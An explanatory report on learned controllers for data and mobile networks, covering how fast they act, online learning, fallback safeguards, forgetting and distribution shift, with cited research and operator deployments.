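# Machine learning that controls networks faster than people can react: robustness, explainability and human oversight

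## How networks are controlled and how fast learned controllers act

Machine learning for network control means running parts of a data or mobile network with rules that a computer has fitted to data or experience. Engineers used to write these rules themselves. A rule may set how fast a computer sends a file, how a base station encodes data for a phone, or which route traffic takes across a country. Some of this control, such as setting download rates, has always been automatic. The newer part is that the rules come from training and, in some systems, keep changing after they enter service.

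This raises concerns about robustness, because the network may fail in conditions its designers did not foresee, and about explainability and oversight, because people may be unable to tell what a controller is doing or to stop it in time. How serious each concern is depends on what these controllers decide, how often they decide it, and whether they actually learn while in use.

### The control loop

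A computer uploading a file has no direct information about how much capacity the links ahead of it have or how many other senders share them. It has to infer both from the acknowledgements that the receiver sends back for the packets (blocks of data) that reach it. If acknowledgements take longer to come back, packets are probably queueing at a busy router. If one never comes, a queue has probably overflowed and the router has dropped the packet. The sender adjusts its rate accordingly, then checks the next acknowledgements.

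Under the classic rule of TCP, the protocol that has carried most web and file traffic, the sender raises its limit on unacknowledged packets by one each round trip and halves it when it detects a loss. A sender with 100 packets in flight and a round trip of 50 milliseconds moves 2,000 packets a second. One loss cuts that to 1,000, and returning to the original rate takes 50 round trips, or 2.5 seconds.

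Engineers call this cycle of measuring, deciding, acting and measuring again a control loop. The measurements are always slightly out of date, here by one round trip. Each action also changes the next measurement, for this sender and for every other sender on the link. Both hand-written and learned controllers face these conditions, which cause much of the trouble with learned ones.

The example involves congestion control, in which each sender decides how fast to send data so that shared links stay busy without overloading. Three other kinds of decision also matter here.

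In link adaptation, the base station chooses how densely to pack the data and how much redundancy to add for each transmission to each phone. If it packs the data too densely, the phone cannot decode it and the station has to send it again. Packing the data too loosely or adding too much redundancy wastes airtime.

A radio access network (RAN) is the set of base stations and software that connects phones to an operator. In an open RAN, or O-RAN, the operator can combine base-station components and software from different suppliers. Control programs called xApps run on a shared controller and do things such as move phones between cells, limit interference, or divide radio capacity among classes of customers. Several xApps can act on the same resources and conflict with each other.

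Traffic engineering chooses routes for traffic in bulk. The operator looks for the routing that minimises the sum of *f*(*u*/*c*) over all links, where *u* is the load on a link, *c* is its capacity, and *f* is a convex function, meaning one that rises ever more steeply as a link fills up. The load on a link is the sum, over all pairs of entry and exit points, of the traffic between them multiplied by the fraction that the routing sends over that link. If *f* is the square and two links have equal capacity, loads of 90 and 10 percent give a sum of 0.82, while an even split gives 0.5, so the convex function favours moving traffic off the crowded link.

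### Policies and the ambition behind them

A policy is the rule that maps what a controller observes to what it does. The TCP rule above is a policy that fits in one sentence. A learned policy is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with thousands or millions of coefficients, called parameters. For link adaptation, the inputs might be a phone's latest reports of signal quality and a record of the transmissions it recently failed to decode, and the output is a choice of encoding.

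Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy tries an action, the training program scores the result with a number called the reward (data delivered, for example), and the program then adjusts the parameters so that actions with a higher total reward become more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the method for mobile networks, explains that engineers do not need to label the right action for every situation or have a complete set of equations for radio conditions, traffic and moving users. The reward can also count effects that arrive later. However, the policy must be allowed to make mistakes, because it learns from them. Training also optimises the reward exactly as written, so if the engineers leave out fairness between phones, training will not account for it.

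It matters a great deal in practice whether a policy makes its mistakes during training or on live traffic. Engineers can train the policy beforehand, in a simulator or on recorded data, then freeze its parameters and test the exact policy that will run. They can also use online learning, in which the policy, or the estimates that drive it, keeps changing on live traffic. Online learning ranges from small corrections of one estimate to continuous retraining.

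In the research literature, "online" reinforcement learning often means only that the policy gathers its own training data by acting in an environment, which may be a simulator. A controller trained this way may have stopped learning long before it is used to serve customers' phones.

The ambition to hand whole networks to such methods took shape when Feamster and Rexford (2017) proposed a "self-driving network" in *Why (and How) Networks Should Run Themselves*. They credited the high-level goal to a workshop and an industry talk earlier that year, so the paper is better read as the first detailed programme for the idea than as its origin. They argued that twenty years before, researchers could still describe a protocol or an application with equations they could solve, but networks had since outgrown this, and the only workable models would be learned from measurements of the whole system.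 Measurement and control also sat in separate tools, they added, which left a human operator in the middle of the loop as a source of delay and error.

The remedy was to couple the two, "eliminating the operator from the management control loop whenever possible". People would state a goal, such as the traffic-engineering objective above or a promise that delay stays below 10 milliseconds 99.9 percent of the time, and software would work out from that goal what to measure and what to do.

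Feamster and Rexford also described a problem that still exists. Network faults are rare and often unique, so a model trained on past failures may not recognise the next one.

### From microseconds to minutes

Feamster and Rexford wanted networks to detect and respond to problems in real time, and they suggested that switches could run simple prediction models on packets passing through them. The meaning of "real time" differs enormously between parts of a network.

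A 5G base station divides time into transmission intervals that last between 1 millisecond and 62.5 microseconds, depending on how the operator configures the radio band. In each interval it has to pick the phones to serve, choose an encoding for each and prepare the signal. Soldati, Tatino and colleagues (2026), who work for Ericsson, give time budgets for the company's equipment in *When AI has no time to think*. The scheduling layer has roughly 200 to 300 microseconds for all its work in mid-band spectrum, and about 50 in high-band spectrum, where the intervals are shorter. Link adaptation, one of the lighter jobs in that layer, has 10 to 30 microseconds in mid-band and about 5 in high-band. By comparison, they allow a conversational AI system up to two seconds, which is around 100,000 times the mid-band budget for link adaptation.

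Neural networks can run faster still when engineers build them into the switches that forward traffic. Ordinary switch chips handle terabits per second, but they lack the multiplication and floating-point arithmetic that neural networks need. Engineers usually work around this by sending measurements to a separate processor, which adds milliseconds of delay.

*FENIX* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead puts a reprogrammable chip (an FPGA) on the same circuit board as the switch chip. The switch chip records packet lengths and the gaps between packets, and sends a sample of these to the FPGA. A neural network on the FPGA classifies the flow's traffic in 1.2 microseconds on average. The switch stores the result and applies it to later packets in the same flow. It could, for example, limit the rate of a flow that looks malicious. Until the result arrives, a simple decision tree on the switch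 chip classifies the flow provisionally.

FENIX is a laboratory prototype that classifies traffic but does not choose routes or sending rates. It is trained entirely offline, and changing the neural network's architecture typically requires regenerating the hardware design. Its fast answers are also sometimes wrong. On a public set of encrypted traffic in seven classes, one version scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. On malware traffic, the same design caught only about a third of the packets from one malware family, Geodo.

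The table lists these figures alongside those for the slower loops. Some rows give the time allowed for computing one decision, and others give the time between decisions, which can be much longer. For example, a mid-band station may have 20 microseconds to compute an encoding that it then uses for most of a millisecond.

| Function | What it decides | Timescale | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference inside a switch | Type of a traffic flow | About 1.2 µs to compute | Gao and colleagues, prototype |
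| Link adaptation, high-band | Encoding for each phone | About 5 µs to compute | Soldati and colleagues |
| Link adaptation, mid-band | Encoding for each phone | About 10 to 30 µs to compute | Soldati and colleagues |
| 5G transmission interval | Which phones to serve, and how | Every 62.5 µs to 1 ms | Soldati and colleagues |
| Congestion control | Sending rate | About once per round trip, often tens of milliseconds | Normal protocol behaviour |
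| xApps | Handovers, shares of capacity | 10 ms to 1 s | O-RAN design range; "sub-second" in Lu and colleagues |
| Network management | Configuration, orchestration | Minutes to hours | Soldati and colleagues |
| Human response | Whether to intervene | Minutes | Assumption, not a measurement |

The last row is the least certain. Suppose an engineer needs five minutes to notice an alarm, find the cause and act, which is quick for an unfamiliar fault. In that time, a cell that makes one decision per millisecond makes 300,000 decisions, and one that decides every 62.5 microseconds makes 4.8 million. These counts are higher if decisions for each phone are counted separately, because the station chooses an encoding for each phone it serves. An xApp on a 10-millisecond loop makes 30,000 decisions in the same five minutes, and one on a one-second loop makes 300.

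Everything in the table down to the xApps acts too fast for a person to review or stop an individual decision. People can still set limits in advance or switch the controller off, but any protection against a single bad decision has to be automatic.

Older controllers also act faster than people can react. Rule-based link adaptation has the same deadlines as the learned kind, and it makes 300,000 decisions in the five minutes an engineer might take to respond. But with a rule-based controller, the engineer can read the rule afterwards and has some idea beforehand of what it will do in unusual conditions.

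### What fits into ten microseconds

The deadline also limits how large a learned policy can be. The available time has to cover fetching the input data, converting it, moving it through memory and then running the model. It also has to cover every phone due for service in all the cells that one processing unit handles. If 20 phones share 20 microseconds, each gets one microsecond.

Soldati and colleagues timed four neural networks, from about 15,000 to 1 million parameters, on a single core of an Intel server processor and on an Nvidia GH200, a high-end AI accelerator. They compared the worst-case times with a budget of 10 microseconds. The ordinary processor was often faster for the small networks, because handing work to the accelerator takes time. The accelerator was faster only with larger models or many requests at once, but networks of half a million to a million parameters missed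 the deadline on both machines.

Rough arithmetic makes this less surprising. A network of 530,000 parameters at four bytes each takes up about 2.1 megabytes. Reading it once in 10 microseconds, to make one decision for one phone, requires a read speed of about 210 gigabytes per second, which is a lot for one processor core.

A station can gain tens or perhaps hundreds of microseconds by starting to compute as soon as a phone's report arrives and reusing the answer for several transmissions. It can also process requests in batches if no answer depends on another. This works for detecting signals but not for link adaptation, where each choice affects the inputs to the next. More powerful hardware costs more, uses more energy and does not remove the handover delay.

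Radio conditions differ greatly between a stadium and a village, and a policy that works well in both would normally need a larger neural network. Ericsson's researchers tested distillation as a way to keep the network small. Engineers first train a large "teacher" network, then train a small "student" network to reproduce the teacher's choices, so the student doesn't have to discover them by trial and error.

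The teacher in their link-adaptation experiment had eight layers and about 115,000 parameters, too many to meet the deadline. The three students had roughly 15,000, 5,000 and 3,500 parameters. The researchers also trained a network the size of the smallest student directly with ordinary reinforcement learning, then tested all the networks on three deployments not used in training. The students kept nearly all of the teacher's throughput on each, while the directly trained small network lost between 10 and 25 percent, depending on the deployment.

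The smallest student and the network trained by trial and error both had about 3,500 parameters. A network of that size can evidently hold a good policy, but trial and error did not find it. The time limit therefore reduces quality less than the parameter counts suggest, at least for this function and in the vendor's own tests. Three unseen deployments are a fair but small test of generalisation, and there is no reason to expect a student that imitates its teacher to do better than the teacher in conditions that neither encountered in training.

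Distillation is harder when the policy must learn on a working network. A policy that learns by acting has to act in time, so engineers cannot run the large teacher on the live network and compress it later. Soldati and colleagues propose two routes. Engineers can train several small teachers, each for one kind of condition, and merge them into a single student. Or they can train the large teacher at a central site and regularly send the base stations new students, which act in the teacher's place and return the data. With this second arrangement, which the experiment used, the policy in each base station changes during training every time a new student arrives.

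### What operators have deployed

Link adaptation is the clearest case of a learned controller that acts faster than people can react and has reached paying customers. Bell Canada ran the first field test of Ericsson's neural-network version on its live network in 2025. Downloads were up to 20 percent faster, and spectral efficiency, the amount of data carried per unit of radio spectrum, rose by up to 10 percent, according to Fierce Network's *Bell Canada tests Ericsson's AI-native link adaptation tech*. In March 2026, AT&T (2026) reported that a proof of concept using the same software on a general-purpose Intel chip achieved up to 20 percent more throughput than rule-based link adaptation.

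On 12 May 2026, Ericsson (2026) announced large commercial trials with T-Mobile on live 5G traffic in the United States. Spectral efficiency rose by close to 10 percent and download throughput by up to 15 percent compared with rule-based methods. Ericsson said the results matched earlier tests in smaller areas. This consistency matters more than the size of the gains, because a policy that had only adapted to a few test sites would probably have performed worse in the larger trials.

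In June Ericsson began selling the feature as part of a software subscription for existing equipment. De Looper, in *Ericsson puts AI inside the radio*, reported that the trial cities included Los Angeles, New York and Salt Lake City, and that T-Mobile was aiming for full commercial deployment in the third quarter of 2026. T-Mobile does not appear to have publicly confirmed that deployment. It next promised another test before the end of the year, without naming a vendor, radio band or targets, as de Looper (2026) reported on 25 November in *T-Mobile teases world's first AI-RAN test before year-end*.

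Adoption is easier to see elsewhere. Orange Spain tried the same Ericsson feature on its live network in Madrid in July (Telecompaper, *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial*). By early September, about 15 Ericsson customers had live deployments or trials of AI in their radio networks (Tomás, 2026, *Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale*). Later that month, the Australian operator Optus reported live-network gains in link adaptation, while SK Telecom of South Korea said such features were difficult to scale across equipment from several vendors (Blackman, 2026, *AI-RAN gets real*). By October, AT&T and Verizon were reporting measurable gains from AI radio features (Tomás, 2026, *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test*).

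The largest figure comes from Ericsson's chief technology officer, Erik Ekudden, who estimated in November that about 60,000 network nodes run AI of this kind, with gains of 20 to 25 percent. IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson's Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* compared this with a press report of about 10 percent from link adaptation at 60,000 base stations, and found no Ericsson document that reconciles the two. Ekudden may have been counting several AI features together, but that is a guess. The figures in all these reports come from vendors and their customers, "up to" marks a best case, and none of them measures how the controller behaves in the worst case. Still, a gain of around 10 percent in spectral efficiency has been reported often enough to take seriously.

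AI has a wider variety of uses in slower control loops, but the published figures are easy to misread. IEEE Techblog's *Network X Americas* quotes Yigal Elbaz, AT&T's network technology chief, as saying that AI already makes about 700,000 changes a day in the company's network. That is about eight a second nationwide. A single cell that makes one link-adaptation decision per millisecond makes 86 million a day, so Elbaz must have been counting much slower decisions, presumably configuration changes. Verizon is rolling out Ericsson software nationwide, whose uses include adjusting antenna coverage and the spread of traffic. IEEE Techblog's *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout* points out that the companies have published maximum gains without giving the area, duration or baseline used to measure them.

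It is unclear from Ericsson's announcements whether the link-adaptation model in these networks learns while it runs. The May announcement describes a neural network that predicts radio conditions in real time, but a frozen model can also predict every millisecond. At the product launch in June, Ericsson stressed "continuous learning", which de Looper explained as retraining or fine-tuning models on data from the network itself so that they do not stay frozen after deployment. Such retraining can take place in a data centre over days or weeks and end in an ordinary software update.

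Most likely, the policy in a customer's base station stays fixed between updates, and the updates use live data. Ericsson's announcements neither show nor rule out that parameters change continuously inside a working base station. The company also does not seem to have published how often it replaces the model or what tests a replacement must pass.

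## Learning while the network is running

Ericsson's link-adaptation policy probably stays fixed between software updates, so engineers can test each version before release. Other controllers change from one second to the next. Researchers use "online learning" for both, and for other methods too. A sender may search for a better rate through small experiments, without keeping any model of the network. A controller may adjust the parameters of a neural policy from live traffic, or leave existing algorithms unchanged and learn when to run each one. Engineers may also collect live data and train a replacement model at intervals. For anyone responsible for the network, the important difference is whether the controller still uses the rule that was tested.

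### Searching for a better sending rate

In *PCC Vivace* (2018), Dong, Meng and colleagues describe a congestion controller that learns without a neural network. The sender divides time into intervals of about one round trip, holds its rate steady during each, and then gives the interval a score:

*u* = *x*^0.9 − 900 · *x* · *g* − 11.35 · *x* · *L*

Here *x* is the sending rate in megabits per second, *g* is how fast the round-trip time is growing (in seconds per second), and *L* is the fraction of packets lost. The first term rewards throughput, but its exponent is below 1, so each extra megabit adds a little less than the one before. The proof that competing Vivace senders settle at equal rates depends on this. The constant 900 is large enough, in theory, to stop 1,000 senders on a 1,000-megabit link from building up a queue. The constant 11.35 lets the sender tolerate random losses of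 up to 5 percent without slowing down.

Suppose a sender is transmitting at 50 megabits per second on a link with spare capacity. It tries a rate 5 percent higher for one interval (52.5) and 5 percent lower for the next (47.5). Neither trial causes delay or loss, so the scores are 52.5^0.9 = 35.33 and 47.5^0.9 = 32.29. Dividing the difference in scores, 3.04, by the difference in rates, 5 megabits per second, gives a gradient of 0.61. Near this rate, each extra megabit per second therefore adds about 0.61 to the score. The sender multiplies the gradient by a step factor that starts at 1, and moves to 50.61 megabits per second. If later trials also favor a higher rate, the factor grows to 2, 3, 5 and 7. It returns to 1 when the direction reverses.

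If the link can carry only 50 megabits per second, a queue builds up during the faster trial, and the round trip lengthens by 0.05 seconds for every second of sending. The delay penalty is 900 × 52.5 × 0.05, or about 2,360 points, compared with a throughput reward of 35. Even if the slower trial's score includes no reward for draining the queue, the gradient is about −470, and a step of that size would take the rate far below zero. Vivace therefore caps each change, initially at 5 percent of the current rate, so the sender slows to 47.5 megabits per second. The cap loosens if several consecutive steps reach it.

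Vivace carries forward only its current rate and a few numbers that control the size of its steps. Its formula and constants never change in use, so a test of the rule still applies however long the sender has been running. One trial in each pair may overload the link, but each trial rate differs from the current rate by only 5 percent.

Dong and colleagues also prove a guarantee about Vivace's regret, the gap between its score and that of the best single fixed rate chosen with hindsight. In the long run, Vivace scores no worse than that rate, even if conditions change in the worst possible way. This is a weak guarantee where capacity swings widely, because a single fixed rate is then an easy standard to meet. The proof also takes network conditions as given, although a different rate might have changed them. Finally, the theorem applies to a version whose steps shrink towards zero, while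 the working version keeps its steps large enough to react.

On an emulated network whose bandwidth, delay and loss changed every five seconds, a variant of Vivace that ignores delay reached 88 percent of the best possible throughput in the median run. But in a replay of recorded conditions on Verizon's LTE network, the standard version had the lowest throughput of all the schemes compared, because of noise in the delay measurements.

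WebRTC, the open-source library behind many video calls in browsers, includes an implementation of Vivace, and Firefox's source tree contains a copy. The code's presence doesn't mean that any browser enables it.

### A policy that changes during live calls

*OnRL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural policy that learned during real users' calls on Taobao Live, Alibaba's live video service. About every 50 milliseconds, the policy uses recent packet loss, delay and throughput to choose one of 25 video bitrates between 0.1 and 2.5 megabits per second. The reward rises with throughput and falls with loss, delay and abrupt bitrate changes.

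The policy assigns a probability to each bitrate, and the software uses those probabilities to pick one at random. After 32 decisions, or about 1.6 seconds, a background process updates the parameters. It compares the reward that followed each choice with the reward normally expected under the policy, then makes better choices more probable and worse ones less probable. The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), discourages large changes in any one update. If the policy gave 1.2 megabits per second a 10 percent chance in some situation and the choice turned out well, the update raises that chance, but the training objective provides no incentive to raise it past 12 percent.

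Drawing at random lets the policy try choices other than the one it currently rates highest, which engineers call exploration. Without it, the policy would never learn that another bitrate works better. A bad choice in a simulator harms no one, but on a live call the policy can only learn that 2 megabits per second is too much for a connection by sending that much, which freezes the viewer's picture. In one ten-minute test on a local network, OnRL's policy overshot the available bandwidth eight times, and each overshoot caused a spike in delay. A later study of live video, *Toward Optimal Live Video Streaming QoE*, found that built-in exploration causes occasional catastrophic events that hold back learned controllers. Such events can go unnoticed when average performance is good.

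OnRL has a fallback for this reason. A detector watches whether packets are arriving increasingly far apart compared with how they were sent, which suggests a growing queue. If the trend crosses a threshold, OnRL switches to Google Congestion Control (GCC), the hand-written rule that WebRTC uses, until the trend subsides. Each switch to GCC adds a penalty to the policy's reward, so that the policy learns to avoid triggering the fallback.

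Zhang and colleagues tested OnRL for a month with 151 users in 30 cities and collected 543 hours of video. The stall rate, which measures how often the video froze but not for how long, fell from 2.04 percent under the standard WebRTC controller to 1.75 percent under OnRL. Packet loss fell from 3.79 to 2.90 percent, and throughput barely changed. Every session ran the standard controller for its first ten minutes and OnRL afterwards, so some of the difference may come from changes that happen as a call goes on. This was a small real-world deployment in which users ran a beta version of the app on iPhones, and five servers ran the policies because the phones' software could not train them.

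The average also combines two opposite results. The stall rate fell from 8.23 to 2.27 percent in sessions with fluctuating throughput, but rose from 0.14 to 1.13 percent in the steadier sessions, which were the majority. Zhang and colleagues suspect that exploration caused overshoots on connections where there was nothing to discover. If they are right, users with good connections had more stalls because of learning that mostly helped others.

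### What the safeguard did to the learning

In a one-hour test on recorded network conditions, the fallback cut OnRL's stall rate from 2.30 to 0.99 percent. It took control 17 times, for a total of 28 seconds. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it acts mostly early in learning and rarely afterwards.

*Loss-tolerant neural video codec aware congestion control for real time video communication* (Xia, Li and Jiang, 2024) examines that early period in a simulator. In the first 30 seconds of training on one network, OnRL switched to GCC 160 times and spent 8 seconds there. The two counts are consistent, since a policy at the start of training makes far more mistakes than one with some experience. But frequent switching affects what the policy learns, because PPO requires every action it learns from to be the policy's own, and GCC chose the actions during those 8 seconds.

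The safeguard also narrowed the range of the policy's experience. With it on, the policy spent more than 70 percent of its time trying actions that raise the sending rate, whereas without it the policy tried increases and decreases about equally. This is probably because GCC did most of the slowing down, so the policy got little practice at it.

Xia and colleagues also describe how the gap could matter later. Suppose a policy trains on a network with deep queues, where delay always rises before packets are lost, and the safeguard steps in before any loss. On a network with short queues, packets are lost with almost no rise in delay beforehand, so the detector doesn't trigger, and the policy has never learned how to respond to loss. The safeguard would then have protected users during training but left the policy less prepared for a network where the safeguard doesn't work.

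Xia and colleagues argue for a video encoder that tolerates lost packets well enough to make the safeguard unnecessary, and their evidence comes from simulation. But their point about missing experience doesn't depend on the encoder, because any fallback that intervenes before a failure also keeps that failure out of the training data.

### Learning inside switches

Data-centre switches can warn senders about congestion by marking packets once a queue passes a threshold. A low threshold keeps queues and delays short but may leave the link partly idle, while raising it keeps the link busy but increases delay. In *ACC*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that the best threshold was about 500 kilobytes when 8 servers each sent 32 flows to one receiver, and 50 kilobytes when 15 servers each sent 8. Operators could take weeks or months to tune such settings by hand, and the traffic could change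 the next day.

ACC gives each switch its own learning agent. The agent reads queue length, link use, the rate of marked packets and the current setting, then picks new marking parameters from a fixed set. It does this at intervals of about ten times the network's round-trip time, or some tens of microseconds in the test network. Engineers train one policy offline on a mixture of traffic, install it on every switch, and let each copy keep training on the traffic its switch carries. Agents exchange some of their experience every few seconds.

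ACC provides the best evidence in this report of a neural policy that keeps learning inside a working network. In a production environment with 300 machines, it increased storage operations per second by up to 20 percent compared with carefully tuned fixed thresholds, and reduced storage transfer time by 30 percent. Yan and colleagues report that operators have used ACC in high-speed data centres.

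ACC limits the harm from exploration by starting from a trained policy and exponentially reducing the chance of exploratory actions over time. This is a sensible way to protect customers, but it means an agent has almost stopped trying alternatives by the time an unfamiliar kind of traffic arrives. If the agent's parameters change after that, it hasn't necessarily found a better setting.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) built *PET*, a later scheme for the same marking task, with closer attention to traffic in which many servers send to one. *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021) tested a controller for data-centre senders in a simulator. It reports that the controller was "being productized" for some of the world's largest data centres, but that does not show that it learned while in service there. In his doctoral research at the University of Glasgow, Kyle Simpson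 put online reinforcement learning on a programmable network card, using older, simpler methods instead of neural networks to make it fit.

### Choosing among existing algorithms

Linux contains many congestion-control algorithms, and each does well on some networks and badly on others. *Mutant* (Pappone, Sacco and Esposito, 2025) learns when to use each algorithm without changing the algorithms themselves. The prototype supports 11 of them. A preliminary contest narrows these to the best six for a given network, and Mutant then chooses among the six every 10 milliseconds.

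The choice is a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who has to work out which slot machine pays best while still paying to play. For each algorithm, Mutant predicts a reward from current network measurements and adds a bonus for uncertainty, √(2 ln *t* / *n*), where *t* is the number of decisions so far and *n* is how often it has chosen that algorithm. It then picks the algorithm with the highest total. After 1,000 decisions, or 10 seconds, an algorithm that has run 500 times gets a bonus of 0.17, and one that has run 10 times gets 1.18. Mutant scales its rewards so that 1 is roughly the best possible, so it will almost certainly try the rarely used algorithm again even if its record is poor. This is still exploration, but only among algorithms that engineers already know.

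On a research network with hosts across the United States and Europe, Mutant had 3.85 percent lower delay than BBR2, the best of the algorithms it chose from, and its throughput remained high. The gain is small, the runs lasted only 30 seconds, and the preliminary contest gave Mutant data about each network beforehand. Mutant is still a research prototype. Oracle's *bpftune using reinforcement learning in bpf* describes a Linux tuning tool that also uses reinforcement learning to pick a TCP algorithm.

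Mutant switches among six algorithms without changing their tested rules, but nobody tested those algorithms running in ten-millisecond turns. After a switch, the new algorithm starts with the old one's limit on unacknowledged packets, while its other internal values date from the last time it ran. Good test results for each algorithm separately therefore don't automatically justify confidence in the combination.

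### Retraining without live experiments

Training at intervals can avoid exploration on users altogether. Agarwal, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Mowgli*, write that worse performance during training has been "a nonstarter for many production services" in video conferencing. Their controller learns from logs that the existing algorithm produces anyway. A company can retrain whenever it has enough new logs, then test the new controller before any customer depends on it. But the logs mostly cover what the old algorithm did, so if it never tried a high rate on a certain kind of connection, they provide little evidence of what would have happened.

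### Catastrophic forgetting

A policy that keeps learning can lose what it already knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, and each update adjusts them to suit the latest data. If those data all come from one kind of traffic, the updates can degrade behaviour that suited another kind. A policy has forgotten an earlier condition if its expected reward there is lower than it was at the end of training on that condition by more than some tolerance.

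*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a simulated web service. Requests go to a group of servers, and one in ten takes ten times as long as it should. The policy decides how long to wait before sending a duplicate request to another server. A short wait reduces the delay from slow requests but adds load, so the right choice depends on how busy the service is. The researchers took their traffic from a production system's records and alternated between several workloads.

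When a workload returned, the policy had to relearn it. Telling the policy which workload was active helped when workloads alternated quickly, because recent data then included all of them, but not when each lasted long enough for training to settle. Storing old experience and training on it repeatedly was also unreliable, because a small store lost the older workloads and a large one gave a new workload too little weight. With a mixture of the two, the policy could handle a new workload but forgot one that appeared rarely.

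Keeping a separate policy for each workload and using a detector to choose among them worked best. The detector could be wrong a tenth of the time without harm. On a day-long trace that changed gradually, this improved the slowest response times by an average of 22 percent over a single policy. But engineers had to know which measurements distinguish one workload from another. A general-purpose change detector did worse than a single policy, and with its default settings it created hundreds of policies. Each new workload also needed its own period of exploration, during which delays could grow without limit unless there was a safeguard.

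Four years later, the problem is still open. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) tested methods for safe learning, methods for reducing forgetting, and combinations of both. The tests used simulated robots, including one that must run within a speed limit while it loses and regains a leg. Existing methods generally failed to respect the safety limits and retain old skills at the same time. Penalising changes to parameters that had been important earlier helped only partly.

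The test used robots, so its numbers won't transfer to networks. It was also easier than running a network in two ways. The software told the learner when conditions had changed, whereas a base station gets no notice when a stadium fills up. The safety limits also applied only on average, so occasional violations were allowed. A network operator may care more about a single outage than about the average.

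### How long a test result lasts

An OnRL policy that updates every 1.6 seconds goes through about 2,250 versions in an hour-long call. Each night a server also averages the parameters of different users' policies to produce starting points for the next day. The stall rate of 1.75 percent is therefore an average over a great many policies. It is evidence of how well the learning procedure worked under that month's conditions, but much weaker evidence of how well the version a user gets next week will work.

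The same goes for ACC. Two switches that start with identical policies will differ once they have carried different traffic, so testing one no longer shows how the other behaves. Forgetting makes this worse, because a later version of a policy may fail a test that an earlier one passed, even though the software has no fault and no engineer decided to change anything.

| System | What changes in use | How often | What an earlier test still covers |
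|---|---|---|---|
| Vivace | Sending rate and step size | Every few round trips | The whole rule |
| OnRL | Parameters of the policy | About every 1.6 seconds, plus a nightly merger | The range of bitrates and the fallback rule |
| ACC | Parameters of each switch's policy | Continually | The menu of settings |
| Mutant | Estimates of which algorithm does best | Every 10 milliseconds | Each algorithm running alone |
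| Periodic retraining | The whole model | At each update | The whole policy, until the next update |

The last column shows that some assurance is still possible while a policy keeps learning. OnRL cannot request more than 2.5 megabits per second, whatever its parameters become, because the limit lies outside the policy. Such limits rule out absurd actions, but a policy can still take a permitted action at the wrong moment, such as requesting 2.5 megabits per second over a connection far too weak for it. Engineers can also test the learning procedure by running it many times through different sequences of conditions and recording the worst policy it produces. This takes much more work than testing one policy and still covers only the sequences they include. Retesting each new version is practical for nightly or monthly updates, but hardly for updates every 1.6 seconds.

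A fixed policy can also have this problem, because its parameters stay the same while the network changes. It may also have been a poor match from the start. Zhang and colleagues tested two simulator-trained controllers under the same recorded conditions in the simulator and on a physical test network. Their stall rates were 65 and 51 percent higher on the physical network. In ten hours of live sessions, OnRL had 78 percent fewer stalls than the better of the two. Hamadanian and colleagues also found that a pretrained policy did badly on a workload far from those it had trained on. Hand-set thresholds also become outdated as the network changes, which is why Yan and colleagues built ACC.

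Policies become outdated at different rates. The Puffer video-streaming experiment, for example, found little benefit from retraining every day. Where conditions change slowly, a policy that is retrained regularly but frozen in between loses little performance, and engineers can repeat last month's test on the same policy to see whether it still suits the network. The case for live updates is stronger where conditions differ between users or change within minutes, as on OnRL's unsteady mobile connections.

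## Distribution shift, including shift that the controller causes

Even a frozen policy can fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. The frequencies with which situations occur in the training data form a probability distribution. Training raises the average reward under that distribution, so situations that were rare or missing have had little or no influence on the parameters. The policy still produces an action in those situations, but there is no particular reason to expect a good one.

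Some changes make the job harder for any controller. If a link loses half its capacity, throughput has to fall. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats robustness as a matter of degree, which engineers judge by comparing systems under the same change. It also warns of performance "cliffs" in deep-learning systems, where a seemingly incidental change causes a sudden collapse.

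### Where shift comes from

Some shifts have outside causes. Viewers of a video service may start connecting by satellite, heavy rain may weaken a high-frequency radio link, or another company may introduce a new congestion-control algorithm on shared links. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) distinguishes two effects of such changes. In covariate shift, the mix of situations changes, as with the satellite viewers. In concept drift, the same measurements come to mean something else, as when the new algorithm responds differently to a full queue. Old data remain useful after covariate shift, but concept drift can make them misleading.

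The training simulator may also have differed from the real network from the start. Timing is a common cause. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing such differences, varies how late measurements arrive, how late actions take effect and how long the controller waits between decisions. Lu and colleagues note that measurements in mobile networks reach controllers late and in aggregated form. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres in 100 milliseconds, or about 35 wavelengths of a typical mid-band signal, and reception can change within half a wavelength. A policy trained on fresh reports would therefore be acting on out-of-date measurements.

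The controller's own actions change the states it observes. A policy trained on logs from an older rule learns about the queues that rule produced, but once the policy takes over, its actions produce different queues.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also counts changes in the reward and in the policy's implementation, such as running the policy at lower numerical precision. That could matter for policies that engineers compress to meet a deadline of a few microseconds.

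### Congestion control outside its training range

*Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) reports the broadest test of learned congestion control under such changes. The researchers spent 404 hours running 6,270 flows, or individual data transfers, through an emulated network. They used real Linux networking software and set the capacity, delay and buffer size of each link.

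The study tested three neural policies, using the frozen models their developers had published. Orca combines a policy with Cubic, the default hand-written algorithm in Linux. Cubic adjusts the sender's limit at every acknowledgement, and the policy corrects that limit at longer intervals. Sage learned from recordings of algorithms already in Linux. Astraea's reward directly includes fairness between competing Astraea senders. The study also covered Vivace, which keeps searching for a better rate, and two hand-written rules. The hand-written rules were Cubic, which slows down when it detects loss, and the third version of Google's BBR, which estimates a link's capacity and its delay when it is empty.

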